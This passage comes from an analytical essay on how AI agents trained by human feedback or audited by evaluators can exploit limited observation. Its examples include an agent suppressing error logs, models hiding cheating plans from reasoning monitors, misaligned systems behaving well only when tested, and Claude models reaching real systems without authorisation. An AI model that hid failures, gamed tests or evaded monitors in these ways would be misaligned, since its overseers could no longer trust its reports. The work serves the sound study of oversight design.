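- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower $E^-$ than the reference policy and is actually worse (a lower $J$).

A policy is "deceptive" here if it systematically produces false beliefs and scores better for it, whether or not it intends to. Overjustification is less familiar, because correcting an underestimate sounds like a good thing. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work. The adviser learns more about the work, but they never discuss what to do next.

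Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best according to $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not according to $J$. Compared with a policy that is best according to $J$ but not according to $J_{\text{obs}}$, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. On any sequence the human's error is either an overestimate or an underestimate, so for every policy

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

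The policy that RLHF selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, which requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes the same point, that an inferior policy can look best only if the evaluation error shifts in its favour by enough to offset its loss in true return.

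The behavior of Holmström's agent resembles both failures. Its effort leads an evaluator who expects none to overestimate its ability, but when the evaluator expects effort, the agent takes on the burden of working to avoid being underestimated.

The theorem assumes that a given sequence of events always produces the same observation. It doesn't establish how large the loss will be or which of the two failures to expect. Lang and colleagues use two small examples to show how both depend on the human's beliefs.

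### Hiding a failed installation

In the first example, an agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets programs use the card for computation. After installing the drivers, it can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install CUDA with an option that discards error messages. The human reads only the log. If CUDA installs successfully, the log shows it with or without that option. If the log shows only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or CUDA failed and the agent hid the error.

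The human dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, by an amount $r$. The table assumes that $r = 1$ and that a human who sees a log mentioning only the drivers thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent has hidden a failure.

| What happened after the drivers were in place | What the log shows | True value | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
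| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed with normal logging | An error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |

To the human, a hidden installation failure looks better than a visible one (−2 against −4), although it is actually worse. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Normal logging is then worth 3.5 on average, and the human values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth only 3 on average but looks worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it. Compared with normal logging, hiding errors looks better by 1 and is worse by 0.5, so average overestimation, the apparent value minus the true value, rises by 1.5.

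More suspicion would help. If $p_H$ is the probability that the human gives to a hidden failure, a log that mentions only the drivers looks worth $1 - p_H(5+r)$. This is better than a visible failure whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the agent gains from concealment unless the human is more than 83 per cent sure that such a log conceals a failure. If the human disliked concealment more, with $r = 5$, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

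Suspicion doesn't lead to the best behaviour, though, when the installation is unlikely to work. If it succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1. RLHF never selects this at any level of suspicion. An attempt with hidden errors either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping, so to the human it always looks at least as good and sometimes much better. A trusting human therefore gets deceptive inflation, with an agent that hides its failures and a true value of −3.4. A human who is 90 per cent suspicious gets overjustification instead, with an agent that tries the installation with normal logging and a true value of −2.5. This agent makes the attempt even though it will probably fail, because a visible error message proves that the agent isn't hiding one.

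### Credit for work that nobody did

In the second example, a missing log entry has the opposite meaning. The agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records errors but not successes. A "verbose" option also records successes, but it produces a long output that the human would prefer not to read.

A quiet success is worth 5 more than stopping after Python, a verbose success is worth 4 more, and a failure is worth 1 less. If the installation succeeds half the time, the quiet default settings are best, with an average gain of 2, compared with 1.5 for the verbose option. But a quiet success leaves the same log as stopping after Python, so the human has to guess which one happened.

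If the human is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, stopping looks worth 4.5, so the agent does nothing. The agent switches to the verbose option when the human's confidence falls below 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, for example, stopping looks worth only 0.5, while the verbose option looks worth its true value of 1.5. The agent never chooses the default settings, however confident the human is, because a default installation either leaves the same log as stopping or shows an error.

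Lang and colleagues tested these thresholds by training agents on rewards inferred from a simulated human's choices. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example it did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

The human can't always solve the problem by grading more cleverly. Lang and colleagues show this with an agent that has three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. Actions *b* and *c* look identical to the human, except that *c* occasionally turns into *a*. If the human favours how *b* and *c* look, the agent always chooses *b*, because *b* looks that way every time. If the human favours how *a* looks, the agent always chooses *a*. So when *c* is the best action, the human can't make the agent prefer it, however they compare the two appearances.

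### What a correct model of the human repairs

Standard RLHF goes wrong in these examples partly because it assumes that the human saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore tried giving the learning system the belief matrix, so that it could account for the human's limited view when inferring the reward. The table shows what the agent learned to do in four settings, all with $r = 1$.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief matrix | Best action | True value lost by standard RLHF |
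|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install with normal logging | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Install with normal logging | Stop | Stop | 3.5 |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Stop | Install with default settings | Install with default settings | 2 |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Install verbosely | Install with default settings | Install with default settings | 0.5 |

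Using the belief matrix repaired three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the second to luck, because in the CUDA example the human's choices don't contain enough information to identify the reward. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the human's choices reveal only the average value of the two. If the human thinks that 10 per cent of successes came with errors suppressed, raising the reward for those successes by 9 and lowering it for ordinary ones by 1 leaves the average unchanged, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. A system that inferred these rewards would fit the human's choices perfectly but train the agent to suppress errors.

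In general, the system can't tell the true return $G$ from $G + G'$ if $G'$ averages to zero under the human's beliefs after every observation, or in symbols if $BG' = 0$. The return also has to be a sum of rewards for individual states, which rules out many candidates for $G'$. Lang and colleagues call whatever remains the *ambiguity*:

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The first term contains every $G'$ that the human's choices can't reveal, and the second contains every return that is a sum of state rewards. In the NumPy example, only zero is in both. From logs that the human can interpret with certainty, the system can learn how much worse a visible failure is than stopping, and from this it can work out the value of stopping after Python. It knows how likely the human thinks a quiet success is, so it can then calculate the value of a quiet success too.

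Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity. With ambiguity, knowing the matrix guarantees little, and they give an example in which a return that fits all the choices leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF. Nobody could write down such a matrix for a real task, because people don't form beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works with beliefs about features of the agent's behaviour instead.

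The evidence for the repair is also modest. The human was simulated, the system received exact choice probabilities instead of a limited sample of choices, and each example had only a handful of possible sequences.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ disappears if the human knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly. The proof uses the fact that posteriors average to the prior, which for this human is the true probability of each sequence under the policy. The human may still misjudge individual runs, but the errors cancel on average. This human could even estimate the policy's average value correctly without looking at any logs.

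In the CUDA example, suppose the agent always attempts the installation and always hides errors. Then whenever the log mentions only the drivers, the installation has failed. A human who knew this would value such a log at −5 instead of −2, and would correctly value hiding errors at 3, below the 3.5 for normal logging.

In this model, the human's estimate is linear in their belief, so the agent's gain comes entirely from errors in that belief. The human's choice probabilities are a nonlinear function of the differences in estimated value, but fitting the reward model inverts that function and recovers the differences.

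"Knowing the policy" is also a stronger condition than it sounds. Holmström's evaluator knows how much effort the agent makes in equilibrium, and the agent still has a reason to make it. In Lang and colleagues' result, the human's belief changes whenever the policy does. If a human correctly believed that an agent never hid errors, and didn't update that belief once training began to change the agent, they would still mistake the first hidden failure for a decision to stop. To meet the condition, the human would have to revise their belief correctly after every policy update, which no human grader could manage.

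### When an assistant has good reasons to hide things

The agents discussed so far all gain at the evaluator's expense, but an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants can also have reasons to obscure what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study such an assistant in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. It shares the human's reward function, but only the human knows exactly what that function is, and each may see things the other doesn't.

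This assistant isn't trying to get a good grade, and in a simple case it behaves much better than the agent that hides errors. Suppose it has to install CUDA on a machine where someone has switched logging off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the human does best not to run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the human runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant benefits from revealing errors because its reward depends on what the human does next.

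Emmons and colleagues define *observation interference* as an action that gives the human less information than some other action with the same effects on the world. They find three reasons a well-meaning assistant might do this.

An assistant may have a reason to hide information from a human when it knows something it can't otherwise communicate. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA so they can install one, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine. If the assistant can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The human can then choose any version listed, and it will work. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages without drawbacks. Real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood,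 so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even for assistants that can write to their users.

Whether this example counts as interference depends on what the human knows about the assistant. A human who knows the assistant's rule gains information, because the shortened list shows which versions are compatible, but one who sees only that versions are missing loses information. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy, which takes the human's knowledge of the rule into account, there is always an optimal solution without interference.

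The assistant may also alter the evidence to find out what the human prefers. Suppose a human chooses between two computers on a shared cluster, and the assistant will have to make similar choices for them later. The human cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, but both of today's machines use ordinary ones. The assistant can learn the preference by making one of them look like a graphics machine and seeing which the human picks. This deceives the human for their own benefit, and it is still deception if the human knows the assistant's policy. If the two can send each other messages freely, the assistant can ask instead. The assistant also has no reason to deceive a human who plays optimally, but in this example optimal play could mean using the choice between two similar machines as a code for a preference about something else, which Emmons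 and colleagues consider implausible.

Finally, the human may make mistakes. Suppose they must choose between two options for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. A full manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, following the Bradley–Terry formula. A human who reads the manual then chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when the better option is worth 1, and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. A human who reads the summary treats the better option as worth its average value of 4, chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, and averages 3.93. The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing the summary.

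Emmons and colleagues prove that for any fixed level of this kind of human error, there is some situation in which the best assistant interferes, and they have no theorem that removes this third reason for interfering. Their proof assumes that people choose more carefully when they think more is at stake, so how much the result matters in practice depends on whether people really do.

They also simulated a human choosing among five products, where the assistant could communicate only by hiding some of them. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The human saw one, and the assistant saw the other for some of the products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for the human. As the human became more reliable, hiding products lowered the payoff more, because it discarded information that only the human had.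 When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff.

These results mean that someone evaluating a trained system can't infer a bad incentive from a missing error message or a shortened list alone. Either could come from an agent that RLHF has rewarded for looking good or from one that is trying to be useful. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they have filtered something and let users override the filtering.

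### What graders believe about the agent

The human in Lang and colleagues' model judges work partly by their beliefs about the agent, and an experiment suggests that real graders do too. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked participants to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car to help improve the car. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving, but one showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error.

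Before grading, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake smoothly. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Of the 259 people recruited, 46 remained in each group after attention checks and balancing. Those who had seen the car crash preferred the cautious driving more than did those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that had watched nothing. Dandekar and colleagues analysed only the answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence, so the result may not extend to less certain judgements.

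Taking the car's ability into account isn't a mistake. A cliff road is a good route for a skilled driver and a bad one for a clumsy driver, and a grader has to guess which kind of driver training will produce. In an idealised setting with noiseless preferences, Dandekar and colleagues prove that errors in this guess reduce the trained policy's return by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the value that the grader assigns to an action, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less.

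They also simulated a robot crossing a grid near cliffs, with a grader who might misjudge how often it moved at random. The robot usually did best when the grader's belief was accurate. A robot that never moved at random scored 7.9 when the grader knew this, and 3.5 when the grader thought it did so 10 per cent of the time. In one exception, a robot that moved at random 10 per cent of the time scored 3.1 with a grader who thought it never did, and 1.5 with a grader who knew the true rate.

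The experiment with people shows that graders' beliefs about an agent's ability can change the grade they give the same behaviour. An agent that made itself look more capable than it was could therefore earn better grades for risky shortcuts, which gives it a motive like that of Holmström's manager. The experiment didn't test whether an agent would learn to exploit these beliefs.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling graders about an agent's known limitations and periodically showing them examples of its current behaviour during training. The examples have to be representative, since leaving out failures would manipulate the graders instead of informing them. They also have to show more than the graders' usual evidence does. Someone who watched the CUDA agent through its normal log would see successes and logs that mention only the drivers, and would learn nothing about hidden errors.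 A sample of complete records would show them that every log mentioning only the drivers concealed a failure. That would raise their suspicion from 50 per cent to nearly 100, well above the 83 per cent at which the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors.

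## Audits and penalties

Showing graders a sample of complete records corrects their beliefs about an agent. A developer can also use such a sample to penalize false reports. Suppose an expert checks a few of the agent's reports by rerunning the tests and reading the code, and the penalty for a false report is larger than what the agent could have gained from it. The agent then has a reason to report honestly even in the many cases that nobody checks.

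### How often to check

Suppose the agent knows that its repair is unsound. It earns 0 if it says so and 1 if it passes the repair off as sound. The evaluator audits a share $q$ of the repairs that the agent reports as sound, and an audit exposes a false report with probability $d$. The agent then loses the approval and pays a penalty $F$. On average, a false report earns

$$(1 - qd) - qdF = 1 - qd(1+F)$$

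so it stops paying once

$$qd \ge \frac{1}{1+F}$$

With a penalty of 4, $qd$ has to reach 0.2. The evaluator has to audit 20 per cent of reports if audits always expose a false one, or 40 per cent if they expose only half of false reports. If audits expose fewer than one false report in five, even auditing everything isn't enough. If the agent loses only the approval, so that $F$ is 0, the evaluator has to catch every false report.

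Heavier penalties let the evaluator audit less often, but they don't reduce an honest agent's average loss from false alarms. If an audit wrongly condemns a sound repair with probability $f$, an honest agent with a sound repair loses $qf(1+F)$ on average. Auditing just often enough to deter false reports means setting $q(1+F) = 1/d$, so this loss is $f/d$, whatever the penalty. Suppose audits expose half of false reports and condemn 5 per cent of true ones. The honest agent then loses a tenth of its reward on average, whether the evaluator audits 40 per cent of reports with a penalty of 4 or 2 per cent with a penalty of 99. The heavier penalty only makes the losses rarer and larger. To reduce the average loss, the evaluator needs audits that better distinguish true reports from false ones.

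The loss also weakens the incentive to do good work, since a sound repair is now worth 0.9 to the agent instead of 1. If the threat deters every false report, any report the audits flag is true.

### Why an unbound evaluator stops checking

When every report is honest, an audit costs money and finds nothing. An evaluator who is free to stop auditing will stop, and the agent will then go back to making false reports. Economists call this problem an *inspection game*, and much of the early work on it concerned arms control.

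In the running example, 30 per cent of jobs are sound. Suppose an audit lowers the evaluator's payoff by 0.1, approving an unsound job lowers it by 1, audits always expose false reports and the agent's penalty is 4. In equilibrium, both sides randomize. The evaluator audits 20 per cent of reports, which leaves the agent indifferent between lying and admitting that a job is unsound. The agent lies often enough to leave the evaluator indifferent between auditing a report and approving the job without an audit, so one in ten of the agent's reports that a job is sound is false. Out of 100 jobs, the agent truthfully reports 30 as sound and lies about 3.3 of the 70 unsound ones, or one in 21.

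Each side's behaviour here depends on the other side's payoffs. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 halves the audit rate, but the agent lies as often as before, because the penalty doesn't change the evaluator's payoffs. Making audits cheaper reduces lying. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, find a similar mix of lying and random audits when quality varies by degrees. In the equilibrium best for the receiver, senders with the best news make precise and true claims, senders with the worst news copy them, and the receiver inspects these claims at random.

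An evaluator who can commit to the 20 per cent audit rate does much better than one who cannot. At that rate, the agent does equally well by lying or being honest, and if the evaluator audits very slightly more often, honesty is strictly better. If the agent is honest, the evaluator loses only 0.6 per 100 jobs, from auditing a fifth of the 30 true reports. Without commitment, the evaluator loses about 0.7 from audits and another 2.7 from approving unsound jobs, or about 3.3 in total. The number of audits is almost the same in both cases, and the agent is no worse off under commitment.

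Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed an inspector who can announce such a random rule in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and treat it as a natural part of the theory. Commitment adds nothing in the evidence games of Hart and colleagues, where grading takes no effort. It can help here because the evaluator is tempted to skip a check to save effort once the announced rule has served its purpose. But *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that an enforcer sometimes does better to let the offender move first and then match its effort to the violations it faces, depending on how strongly each side responds to the other.

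A developer can commit to audits fairly easily, because a program that picks a fifth of all reports for checking will keep doing so even when the checks find nothing. The greater risk is that a manager sees a year of clean results and cuts the audit budget.

### Where to spend the checks

An evaluator can also choose which claims to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a lender who can't see a borrower's income without paying to verify it. The repayment must be the same for every income that the lender doesn't verify, or the borrower would report the unverified income with the lowest repayment. The resulting contract looks like ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it.

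With grades, the evaluator has reason to suspect high claims. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the evaluator's loss is the squared gap between grade and quality, and each conclusive audit adds 0.04 to that loss. The evaluator could grade every claim of 0.4 or less at 0.2 without an audit and audit every higher claim, grading true ones at their quality and false ones at 0. No agent gains by lying, and the evaluator's average loss is 0.029, compared with 0.04 for auditing everything and 0.083 for auditing nothing. This rule, too, requires the evaluator to commit to auditing, because only agents with work above 0.4 make claims that trigger an audit, so the audits never uncover a lie. Townsend also noted that verifying at random can reduce the loss further, as it does in the inspection game.

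In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider an evaluator who has one prize to award and can't fine anyone. Each candidate wants the prize and knows how much the evaluator would gain by awarding it to them. Under the best rule, the evaluator picks a favoured candidate and a threshold in advance. The favoured candidate wins without a check unless a rival's claim, minus the cost of checking it, is above the threshold. In that case, the evaluator checks the candidate whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking, and gives them the prize if the claim is true.

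Suppose two coding agents each write a repair and the developer can use only one. The value of each repair is uniform between 0 and 1, and checking a repair subtracts 0.08 from the developer's payoff. The formula of Ben-Porath and colleagues implies that the developer should take the favoured agent's repair unchecked if the other agent claims less than 0.4, and otherwise check the higher claim. The developer's average payoff is then 0.61, compared with 0.59 for always checking the higher claim and 0.5 for never checking. The favoured agent can't improve its chances by exaggerating, because its own claim matters only when the developer will check the winner.

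### Detecting lies without punishing them

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a weaker form of oversight. The sender commits to a rule for what to say, and if a statement is false, the receiver finds out with some probability. Lying carries no penalty, so detection matters only because it changes the receiver's belief.

Without lie detection, an agent in the running example that can commit does best by calling all 30 sound jobs sound, along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Suppose the evaluator now catches half of all false statements. If the agent didn't change its behaviour, a claim that survived would be more credible than approval requires. The agent can therefore call 60 unsound jobs sound. The evaluator catches 30 of these, and the other 30 pass along with the sound jobs, as before.

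| Share of lies detected | Unsound jobs called sound, out of 70 | Jobs approved, out of 100 | Correct judgements, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 25% | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 57% | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 80% | 67 | 47 | 83 |
| 100% | Irrelevant | 30 | 100 |

Detection starts to help the evaluator once the agent has no more unsound jobs to lie about. If the prior is $\mu$ and the approval threshold is $t$, this happens when the detection rate exceeds

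$$1 - \frac{\mu(1-t)}{t(1-\mu)}$$

which is 4/7, or 57 per cent, in the example. Above this rate, the agent also calls some of its sound jobs unsound. At a detection rate of 80 per cent it does this to 17 of the 30. The evaluator approves these jobs if it catches the lie, since it then knows that they are sound. It also approves jobs described as unsound if it detects no lie, because half of them are sound. An unsound job described truthfully can therefore win approval with no risk of exposure.

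Even perfect lie detection doesn't help the evaluator if the agent can be vague. The agent can admit that 40 jobs are unsound and say that the other 60 may or may not be sound. This is always true, so there is no lie to detect, and the evaluator still approves the 60. Min and Ederer also prove that with three or more possible states, detection never changes either side's payoff, however reliable it is, even if the agent can't be vague. In their model, lie detection helps the evaluator only if the evaluator insists on a definite answer to a yes-or-no question and catches most false answers.

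False alarms make the agent worse off without helping the evaluator, at least when false alarms and detection are both rare enough. If 5 per cent of true statements set off an alarm, the agent's approval rate falls from 60 to 57 per cent, but the evaluator is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

Better detection can even harm the evaluator if the agent's commitment is weak. Suppose the agent's announced rule binds it only one time in three. When the evaluator catches fewer than about 36 per cent of lies, it doesn't believe any claim that a job is sound. In the equilibrium that is best for the agent, the agent calls all its sound jobs unsound and hopes the evaluator catches the lie. At a detection rate of 35 per cent, the evaluator judges 80 or 81 jobs in 100 correctly. Just above 36 per cent, claims of soundness become credible enough for the agent to exploit, and the evaluator again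 judges only 70 in 100 correctly.

A penalty would change these results. With a penalty of 4 and a detection rate of only 25 per cent, the agent would lose an average of 0.25 for each false claim of soundness, so it would stop making such claims.

### Tests that look like real use

Audits are less useful if the agent can tell when one is happening. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an evaluator who tests an AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. The system may share the evaluator's goals or may be *misaligned*, meaning it would act differently if it were free to choose. The evaluator can't punish it or restrict what it does once deployed. A misaligned system that recognises tests will behave well in all of them and badly afterwards, so the evaluator learns nothing from testing it.

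Suppose instead that the evaluator runs $N$ tests that look exactly like real use, and resets the system's memory each time. The system can't tell which case it is in, so it has to behave well with the same probability $p$ every time. The evaluator deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. Once deployed, a misaligned system earns $R$ for bad behaviour and loses 1 for good behaviour, and it earns 0 if the evaluator doesn't deploy it. Its expected payoff is

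$$p^N\,[R - (R+1)p]$$

which is highest at

$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$$

If $R$ is 4, a misaligned system behaves well 40 per cent of the time when there is one test, 73 per cent when there are ten and 76 per cent when there are twenty. One test therefore catches 60 per cent of misaligned systems, ten catch 96 per cent and twenty catch 99.6 per cent. Enough tests will catch the system because, although more tests make it behave well more often, it will never do so more than 80 per cent of the time. Above that level, deployment would be worse for it than rejection.

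The uncertainty can also improve how the system behaves after deployment. If an evaluator commits to deploying any system that behaves well in just under 80 per cent of a large number of tests, even misaligned systems will be deployed, and they will behave well almost 80 per cent of the time. Deploying them is worthwhile if the evaluator gains as much from good behaviour as it loses from bad. The evaluator needs this commitment to improve behaviour, though not to catch misaligned systems. Without it, an evaluator that found a misaligned system worth deploying would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the system would have no reason to behave well.

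Alternatively, the evaluator can let the system remember its tests but draw the number of tests at random. If every number from zero to nine is equally likely, a misaligned system misbehaves at the first opportunity, and the evaluator catches it nine times in ten. The other time, the number is zero, and the evaluator has to deploy the system untested. Chen and colleagues prove that the tests are worthless if the evaluator can back out of deploying an untested system.

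The system may pick up clues about whether it is being tested or in real use. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests still catch misaligned systems if every clue the system might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. This condition does not require every test to be realistic, but it is difficult to guarantee. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

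The model also assumes that the evaluator can tell good behaviour from bad in every test. But a coding agent that hides errors is a problem because the evaluator may not notice them. Making tests hard to distinguish from real use also creates a risk, because an agent may treat a real system as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

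### Keeping the test questions private

An evaluator can also get an agent to behave well on more tasks by hiding which tasks count. Truong, Wang and colleagues apply this idea to companies that train models to do well on public benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026). The company is the agent, and the evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the company will train for those. But when the evaluator draws one task at random from a private list, the company does best by training for every task it thinks might be on the list, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is.

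A private list of test tasks can lead a company to train even on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the company thinks they might come up. The evaluator gains here because the company is wrong about the test, whereas elsewhere in this subject agents gain from evaluators' mistaken beliefs about them. A company that correctly guessed how narrow the private list was would train narrowly. Truong and colleagues prove that the evaluator's loss is at most proportional to the distance between the company's beliefs about the test and the tasks' true importance.

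Repeated tests give the company a chance to learn this. If the evaluator uses $k$ tasks in each round, the variance of the score is roughly $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between tasks, so more tasks make the score more reliable. But the company sees $kt$ tasks after $t$ rounds. In the version that Truong and colleagues analyse, with $M$ possible tasks, the upper limit on the evaluator's loss grows in proportion to

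$$\frac{kt}{kt + M}$$

With 400 possible tasks and 100 rounds, this is 0.2 for one task per round and 0.8 for sixteen. Using sixteen tasks reduces the variance of the score by a factor of about sixteen if the private list is long, but it reveals much more about what the evaluator tests.

The evaluator can offset the leak by finding gaps in its list and filling them, for instance after users report failures that the benchmark missed. If it corrects a share $\rho$ of the list's bias in each round, and variance and misdirected training count equally as losses, the best number of tasks is

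$$k^* = \frac{\sigma \rho M}{\sqrt{\rho M} - \sigma}$$

provided that $\rho M$ is greater than $\sigma^2$. For 400 pass-or-fail tasks that a model passes half the time, $\sigma$ is 0.5. The formula then gives between three and four tasks per round when $\rho$ is 0.1, and almost five when it is 0.2. These numbers depend on the equal weighting, which is arbitrary, but they show why faster correction allows an evaluator to reveal more.

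Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and an evaluator who knew about only four of the eight underlying skills. Without correction, the loss grew over time, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating the list slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. The simulated company followed the model's assumptions, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but not how real companies respond to private tests.

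A coding agent in training could learn about its auditors in the same way. If they always rerun the tests but never read the code, its rewards will reflect that, even if nobody tells the agent.

### How accurate audits are today

The audit condition depends on $d$, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often audits of leading AI models catch misbehaviour. METR, which evaluates such models, examined Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher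 risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was light, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and concerned rarer and more serious behaviour than false claims about a repair. It is still a reason not to assume that $d$ is high.

Anthropic's search for its cybersecurity incidents shows how an audit can fail before anyone judges a transcript. The company first used an AI search to select about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, then scanned them and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, so $q$ was zero for that set and the accuracy of the scan made no difference. Anthropic found the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million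 transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but it can't show how many unknown incidents the same method would miss.

The audited company also helps set the terms on which an auditor's findings are published. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. In this review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold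 for automated research.

### A penalty is a reward for the monitor's belief

So far $d$ has been fixed, but an agent can often reduce it. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, estimates from some evidence how likely it is that the agent misbehaved, and raises an alarm if the estimate is high enough. A penalty for what the monitor finds therefore gives the agent an incentive to keep this estimate low. The agent can do so by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that are harder to recognise.

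Suppose the evaluator audits 40 per cent of reports, audits expose half of the false ones and the penalty is 4, so lying just fails to pay. If the agent can halve the detection rate by spending 0.1 on tidying its code and logs, a false report earns

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

and lying pays again. Raising the penalty to 9 would stop this particular lie, but it would also double what the agent saves by each further reduction in the chance of detection.

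The same two sources of gain exist when the evaluator is a monitor. A monitor raises an alarm when its suspicion passes a threshold, so an agent gains by keeping suspicion just below that threshold, even if the monitor reasons perfectly. The agent can also gain from the monitor's errors, because a monitor that learned what misbehaviour looks like from earlier versions of the agent is wrong about how the current version behaves. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that heavily penalising a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat taught it to hide the plan and keep cheating.

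A training penalty, like those Wei and colleagues tried with their courtroom models, is safest when it depends on something the agent can't disguise, such as whether a program later fails. A developer that has to rely on a monitor's judgement can keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to check whether the agent has learned to hide things from the first. But if the developer keeps retraining until the second monitor flags nothing, it selects for agents that neither monitor catches.

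## Hearing from a second agent with different interests

A monitor helps only as far as it can recognise misbehaviour. A developer could instead give a second agent the same log as the first agent and reward it whenever the evaluator rejects the first agent's work. The second agent would then gain by pointing out whatever the first omitted.

### Opposed agents with the same evidence

In the earlier example, a coding agent ran the imperfect tests five times and showed only the single pass, and an evaluator who thought there was only one run approved the job. A critic that benefits if the job is rejected will show the four failures, and the evaluator will then reject it. Whatever the results, the first agent shows every pass and the critic shows every failure, so the evaluator sees all five results.

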